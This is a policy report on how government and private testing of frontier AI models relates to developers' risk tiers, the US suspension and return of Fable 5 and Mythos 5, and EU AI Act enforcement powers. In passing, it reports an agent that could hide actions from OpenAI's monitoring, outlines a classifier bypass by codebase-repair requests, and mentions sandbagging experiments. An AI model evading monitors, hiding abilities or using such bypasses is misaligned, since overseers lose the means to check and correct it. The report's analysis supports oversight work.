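Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

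Institutes' published work is much more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. UK AISI has tested whether a model helps novices write better laboratory plans, and its troubleshooting questions cover advice they would need. Neither is much evidence of whether a team of trained scientists could use a model in place of a top specialist. Anthropic's negative judgement on CB-2 therefore concerns a capability that is especially hard to test, and it needs more support than the positive judgement on CB-1.

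The policy doesn't require that support to come from an outsider. Whether external review is compulsory depends on the separate threshold for automated research, not on a model's position relative to CB-2. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The new wording may well be better, but an institute that had built a test around the old wording would have had to check whether its results still applied.

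The two classes differ less in practice than their names suggest. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain filters, access controls and monitoring. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. An institute that disagreed with Anthropic about whether a model belonged in CB-2 would mainly be arguing for broader safeguards, and might achieve more by showing which dangerous uses the current safeguards don't cover.

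### Finding flaws or lending credit

One view is that institutes are most useful when they find flaws that developers then fix, and the events of 2025 support this view well. The British government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly describes UK AISI as working with companies to strengthen safeguards. Companies also have their own reasons to improve, so the institutes aren't responsible for all the progress.

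A reported fix is also weaker evidence than a verified one. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two private safety non-profits, found that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. An institute that reports a flaw and never retests the system likewise can't confirm that the flaw was fixed.

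Critics can argue that an institute lends its credibility to a decision it didn't make and perhaps couldn't have changed. On this view, a company chooses its model's risk tier, decides to release the model, and then mentions that a government institute tested it. Customers and politicians may take this as official approval, although UK AISI refuses to call any system safe.

When a company claims that its model's risk is low, mentioning an institute alongside the claim could reassure people far more than the institute's findings would justify. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is one such claim, and Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 is another. Astra's classification is a poor example of this problem, even though OpenAI reached it before citing any government test, because a company has little need of official backing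 to say that its own model is dangerous.

OpenAI's programme of "embedded assessors", who work inside the company, has drawn a related complaint. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors, all private organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies.

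Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have very narrow access and can't read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

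The terms leave assessors some independence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. These terms would make it hard for OpenAI to turn a bad report into a good one, but readers might not see the evidence behind the report.

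OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the public may not hear of a weakness until the company is ready to announce a fix.

The best reply to the charge of borrowed credibility is that institutes sometimes publish results that developers would rather not see. UK AISI did so with its Astra simulation, less than a month after OpenAI had called the model its most aligned yet. The possibility of such a result may also make a company more careful when it chooses a tier, since it would be embarrassing if an institute soon proved it wrong. This effect could be important, but there would be almost no public evidence of it.

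There is stronger evidence that institutes' findings have led developers to fix problems than that they have influenced the risk tiers developers assign to their models. The criticism that companies are borrowing an institute's credibility is most plausible where a company cites the institute to support a claim of low risk. Developers could settle much of the argument by recording a provisional tier before an institute starts testing, then publishing it with the final tier and the reasons for any change.

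## How has the US government used tests to restrict or clear models?

The US government tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2026, a private company's discovery led it to go further and force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launch. It allowed them back once government testers had examined the fixes. Government tests played a clearer role in clearing the models than in restricting them, although the public knows only secondhand what CAISI (as CAISSI was then called) concluded.

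### The voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the priorities set by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers.

The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. Testers who also had a version of a model with reduced safeguards could see how it handles an attack method that only the intelligence agencies know about. But NIST did not announce any power to delay or block a release.

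The agreements didn't settle which part of the government should lead. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. The plans for a new executive order seemed to favour the spy agencies.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a scheme for covered frontier models. The scheme concerns only cyber capability. The three bodies had to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", decide how capable a model must be to count as covered, and design a framework through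 which developers could bring their models to the government.

CAISI has a small role under the order. The three bodies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, about the scheme as a whole. But the NSA's director does not have to consult either official on the final determination. CAISI, which has the government's most experienced testers of AI models, is therefore not guaranteed a say in which models the government designates.

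It is also unclear what the NSA's director determines. Trump's phrase, "such a determination", follows a sentence about building the benchmark, setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers. Breaking Defense (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA defines the class. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd seems to read it as a power to decide when to share assessments. It could also mean that the director designates individual models. If the director only sets the threshold, someone else would have to decide whether a particular model has crossed it.

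Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access to the model and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government has access for up to 30 days before those partners do, so the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days would give testers time for many long runs on a cyber range, but Trump set no minimum.

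Trump wanted the scheme to help defenders as well as contain danger. He told agencies in the same order to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The designation is therefore partly a way to decide who should get a powerful model first.

Developers can't avoid assessment by declining to share a model. Breaking Defense notes that the NSA can run its benchmark on any model it can reach, and that officials may or may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

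The clause against mandatory licensing in Trump's order limits what agencies can do under Section 3, but they keep their powers under other laws. Lutnick used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models in cyber defence.

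The US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Another source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government hadn't objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the second doesn't show that the government approved the release.

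Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

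Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

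Lutnick relied on export-control law rather than Trump's order, so the order's clause against licensing didn't stop him. His power to do this under that law is disputed, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of Anthropic's customers has sued.

### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This formal reason explains why the controls covered foreigners, but not why officials acted on 12 June rather than 9 June, when the same services could have tried to get access.

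Amazon's discovery explains the timing of the export controls. Officials believed that the bypass gave users dangerous hacking abilities, and Anthropic's arguments did not change their minds. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, reports that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's view that the company brought the controls on itself by refusing to repair the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness".

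An administration official also gave Axios a reason for singling out Anthropic. The official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is the closest officials came to stating a threshold, but they defined it by naming a model, not a test or a score.

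Officials had other reasons for distrust. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

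If these reports are right, Amazon's finding may have given some officials an opportunity to make a decision they already wanted. That makes the case a weaker example of a government acting on a test, because the same finding about another company's model might have led only to a phone call.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic agreed that Amazon had found a way round its safeguards but denied that this mattered much. On 12 June it described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

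Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it listed for the exploit could reproduce it. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

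This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. If the technique also worked on harder tasks, it might have given attackers access to abilities that Haiku lacks. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities, but this is a negative finding, and the company reached it while trying to get its product back on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also sided with the company. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

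The design of Fable's classifiers helps explain the disagreement. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user can therefore get past a classifier and still receive only routine help with finding bugs. Anthropic said Amazon had done only this and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities. Officials saw a weakness in the safeguards of a model whose full abilities they feared. Neither side disputed those abilities, and Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

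The two sides therefore needed an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and none existed. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but perhaps higher on effort, since Anthropic had told officials that the technique was relatively simple. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the government to have its own standing process for collecting jailbreak reports, judging their severity and deciding how to respond. That seems better than leaving it to the companies, which have an interest in low scores.

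Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release anything. This was more than a complaint about lost sales, because the law Anthropic wanted could later be used against it. But a statutory process wouldn't necessarily have helped Anthropic in June, since a regulator with clear powers and the same report from Amazon might also have suspended Fable 5 while it investigated.

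### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within days. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had determined appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list at any time.

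Mythos 5 returned sooner than Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, and Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The two were the same model underneath, so a capability test would have given much the same result for both, and the choice of customers probably mattered more to the decision than anything a tester could measure.

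Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Various agency heads approved the changes, the US official told Axios. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

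Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown. The summary also conflicts somewhat with the US official's statement that CAISI had found the first repairs inadequate. Both could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but the repairs only partly fixed the one known weakness. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and without CAISI's own report, outsiders cannot tell what CAISI measured.

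### Which tests counted

| What was tested | Who ran the test | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards, before launch | The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic | Anthropic released the model |
| A way round those safeguards | Amazon | The government imposed controls about a day after Jassy's call |
| The risk, after Amazon's warning | The US government, with no details public | Unclear |
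| Whether other models could do the same | Anthropic | The controls stayed |
| Anthropic's first repairs | CAISI and the NSA | Anthropic made further repairs |
| The old and new safeguards | CAISI | The government lifted the controls |

The government has said, or at least implied, that it did its own testing before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

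Kessler didn't say when CAISI did its evaluation or what it found. The US official quoted by Axios said that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after Lutnick's letter. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and the letter went out the next afternoon. The government would have had about a day to run any test prompted by the warning, which is enough to confirm that a known trick works but probably not enough to learn how much an attacker could do with it. CAISI may also have measured the model's hacking ability before the launch, which would support the undisputed view that the model was dangerous without safeguards.

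Amazon's test is the only one that the public record clearly connects with the restriction, and it concerned safeguards. No institute's capability assessment is known to have moved the models into a more dangerous class. If anything, the earlier government tests had supported release, since the models were released after months of cooperation and a search for universal jailbreaks. Amazon's success didn't contradict those tests, because a team that finds no universal jailbreak can still miss a narrow one. But it shows that a good result gives a developer little protection against a later restriction, even when a government institute helped to produce it.

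CAISI and the NSA had far more influence on the clearance. When they judged the first repairs inadequate, Anthropic had to do more work and the model stayed offline. No other finding by an institute is publicly known to have had as much influence in the United States. Their approval may have been necessary but not sufficient, since agency heads also had to agree and Lutnick signed the letters.

Even so, the case is poor evidence that a government can classify models by testing them. Officials never published a standard that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. The repair dealt with only one technique, and Anthropic maintained throughout that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible. If the standard was that a Mythos-level model must have no known bypass, the next discovery would mean another shutdown. If bypasses were acceptable as long as they gave attackers nothing new,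 Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that Fable 5 had met the standard all along.

The episode gave developers a strong reason to cooperate with testers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help the evaluators and computing power for their research. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in Trump's order. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". That may overstate it, because the government has used the controls publicly against only one company. But developers that watched a rival lose its best product overnight may not feel safe refusing a test.

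### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under government pressure but without a public order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. It was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and had told officials who they were. OpenAI expected to make the model generally available in the coming weeks. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

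The arrangement resembled the one in Section 3 of Trump's order, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework. It is unclear whether any government test prompted the restriction. OpenAI said it had "previewed" the model's capabilities, which might mean that officials tested the model or only that they saw the company's own results. On 3 July, Axios reported that the model was still on hold and that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes the limit as a government request. Nobody has published a finding that would explain why GPT-5.6 needed a restricted release or why a wider release later became acceptable.

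The request also seems inconsistent with what the administration official told Axios two weeks earlier, that other companies' models were not threats because they fell short of Mythos. Officials may have concluded that GPT-5.6 was stronger than the models they had been thinking of, or they may have wanted to treat the two companies alike. A published test result could have shown which explanation was right.

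### The August framework and GPT-6 Astra

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Public information about the framework comes mainly from people who attended briefings.

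Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the briefing, that the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". The definition was still vague a month later, when another source described it to Axios, in a *Scoop* of September 2026, as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The same report listed who reviews the models as one of the open questions.

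This reported definition differs from the one in Trump's order, which called for a threshold of cyber capability that doesn't depend on what other models can do. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models. A model covered in August could drop out of the class by December because better ones had appeared, even though it was no less dangerous. A new model could also qualify by being the best at something other than hacking, if "national security risks" extends that far. The secret benchmark may resolve these problems, but a developer that hasn't seen it can't tell from the reported wording whether its model is covered.

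Excluding open models leaves a larger gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after release. There are practical reasons for this, since nobody can recall published weights and Chinese developers have little reason to seek US approval. But the best open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a capability that puts a closed model under review could soon be available to anyone in an open model that the framework doesn't cover.

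*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

In early September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". He also said that working closely with the American and British institutes, and with others, would become more important as models became more capable.

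Astra should have been a clear case for the new scheme because it was a closed model, it was among the strongest available, and OpenAI had put it in its highest cyber tier. But neither Altman nor the government has said publicly whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model, which agency tested it, or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

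## What legal force do such assessments have in the EU, the UK and US states?

No law in the EU, the UK, California or New York lets an institute's finding alone place a model in a risk class. The EU comes closest to a legal classification scheme, because the European Commission can classify a model, test it and require its developer to withdraw it. An institute could supply evidence at several stages, but the Commission decides. UK AISI's findings are not legally binding, and the California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish their own policies and test results.

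### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

The AI Act has a single class, without tiers, for the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's updated text of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

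The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Developers must also count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, according to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble.

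A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sees this as the appeal of a compute threshold, but calls such a threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk". Better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute, and cheap additional training can change what a model can do.

An institute's tests add almost nothing to the EU classification of the leading models. A company that trains one almost certainly crosses the compute threshold long before UK AISI sees a finished version, and there is no higher class. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range couldn't have raised its EU class, though it might affect what the Commission does about the model afterwards.

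Findings matter more for models below the compute threshold. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model that took over a test network in three of ten attempts, was trained with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. It would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it could still be classified as a systemic-risk model if it had them. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Larch's three takeovers would show this only if the most advanced models did little or no better on the same network.

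Because the EU test is comparative, a ranking can be more useful than a score. The American and British institutes jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. That finding is of little use to a company with a fixed threshold, but it bears directly on the EU test. It is less clear how far behind the leaders a model can be and still count as matching them, which could matter a great deal for the best open models.

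Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. If UK AISI told Larch's developer that the model had matched the leading models, the developer would find it hard to argue later that it hadn't known.

If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. They also include evaluations of the model's capabilities, which is where an institute's report would most naturally fit. But the Commission makes an overall assessment, so it could designate a model with middling test scores because millions of people use it, or decline to designate one that did well on a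 single cyber range.

Under Article 52, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer could therefore attach an institute's report that the model had failed its capability tests. But the developer has to persuade the Commission, and ten failed attempts with a small computing budget shouldn't be enough.

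More developers may want to contest the presumption. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they asked for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Such a procedure would create demand for negative findings, the kind institutes are least able to provide.

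A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new decision, but only after six months and with new, detailed and objective reasons. An institute's later test could supply such reasons. A model that was among the most advanced when the Commission designated it could be well behind newer ones by the time its developer can ask.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, subject to trade secret protection. The American scheme for covered frontier models has no comparable public list.

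### Alerts from the scientific panel

An institute that wanted the Commission to look at a model could send its evidence to the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve for two years, may not have conflicts of interest with AI companies, and can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority.

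Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. This is a low standard, and one well-documented attack on a cyber range might meet it. The panel must give its reasons and the facts behind them. It may include information it has gathered on its own initiative, so an institute's published report would seem to fit easily.

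If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer before issuing an alert. These might include private reports from UK AISI or CAISI. The AI Office may refuse the request, and the developer could argue that its agreement with an institute prevents it from handing over such reports.

An alert can trigger further review but does not guarantee it. The Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter after informing the board of national representatives that advises it, but it doesn't have to. An institute's finding therefore leads to review by this route only if the panel sees grounds for suspicion and the Commission then decides the matter is worth pursuing.

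### Testing a model and ordering measures

The AI Office can test a model itself under *Article 92* after consulting the board. It can do this to check a developer's compliance with the Act when the documents the Office has received aren't enough, or to investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also use these powers to check an alert that a model outside the class belongs in it.

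The European Commission can demand far more access than UK AISI usually gets. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may cover the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the test, and the Commission can make it turn off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. Access to the weights should let testers fine-tune a model, which was the most reliable way to restore hidden abilities in UK AISI's sandbagging experiment.

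The Commission may also appoint independent experts to test on its behalf, who must have the right expertise and be independent of every AI provider. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether it has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. That wording suggests an organisation can be an expert, so an institute isn't obviously ruled out.

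UK AISI would nonetheless be an awkward choice of expert. It has access arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a developer could cite these in the written objections the regulation allows. The Commission must consider such relationships but needn't treat them as disqualifying. A developer's objection can end an appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. UK AISI is also part of a foreign government. American companies might object to giving it their model weights under a European order, and it might be uneasy about promising not to share what it learned with British security officials.

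The Commission could avoid some of these problems by hiring an institute based in an EU country or individual members of the scientific panel, whom it can appoint without an open call. If it did neither, it could still read an institute's published reports, but it would be relying on tests whose conditions it hadn't set.

After an evaluation, the Commission can use *Article 93* to request that a developer meet certain legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

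The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. A test that UK AISI ran under its own agreement with the developer wouldn't count as such an evaluation, however serious the result. The Commission would have to repeat the work, or appoint someone to do it, before it could request new safeguards on that basis. This probably helps protect against acting on a flawed test, though it takes time.

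Article 93 sets no such explicit condition for a restriction or recall, which is odd because those measures are harsher. Any measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a developer would surely challenge a recall based only on another body's test. The AI Office can also first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards that satisfy the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

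In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. Under the regulation, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An institute's finding could establish the risk, but the Commission would also need evidence of a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk. By contrast, the US government's controls on Fable 5 didn't depend on any breach by Anthropic.

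### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The classes that most resemble developers' own tiers are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

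A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework with "systemic risk tiers". It must describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when its models will go beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance. These conditions are sensible because a company could otherwise choose a threshold after seeing the score. But each company writes its own tiers, so two signatories can put the same capability in different ones.

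The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market. It must also complete a full risk assessment and decide whether the risk is acceptable before the model goes on the market. If it judges the risk too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. The AI Office receives the reports but doesn't approve the tier in advance.

Signatories must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" the views of outsiders, including governments, affect a decision to go ahead. A company could comply by writing that governments have no influence on its decisions, but few would want to publish that. The requirement may therefore push companies to say what they do with an institute's report, which the leading developers' own policies don't commit them to do.

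The Code separately requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they have made reasonable efforts and can't find an evaluator. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and strict security, and the company must give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

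UK AISI and CAISI would probably meet the requirements on expertise and security, and nothing in this summary excludes a government body. Independence is harder to judge because the EU hadn't finished defining it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how well qualified these evaluators should be. The Commission was developing rules for evaluators that companies engage, and the workshop didn't cover the experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. An institute might therefore be acceptable as a company's evaluator but not as a Commission-appointed expert, or the reverse.

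Even an institute that qualifies may not provide all the testing a signatory needs. UK AISI chooses what to test, and its work on cyber-attacks and weapons covers only some of the EU's systemic risks, which also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). A company that used UK AISI would still need other evaluators for the rest. If the institute was too busy to test a model, the company might claim it had made reasonable efforts and go without the test.

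### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could first enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The regulation on evaluations followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By then the AI Office had a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and the scientific panel had met for the first time. The Commission had also opened a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models to report suspected breaches by the models' developers. A company could attach an institute's findings to its report.

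The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. There were two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

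The question about external evaluations could bring institutes' work into the Commission's files, because a developer might answer by describing its tests with UK AISI. If the AI Office finds the answers insufficient, it can then test the model itself.

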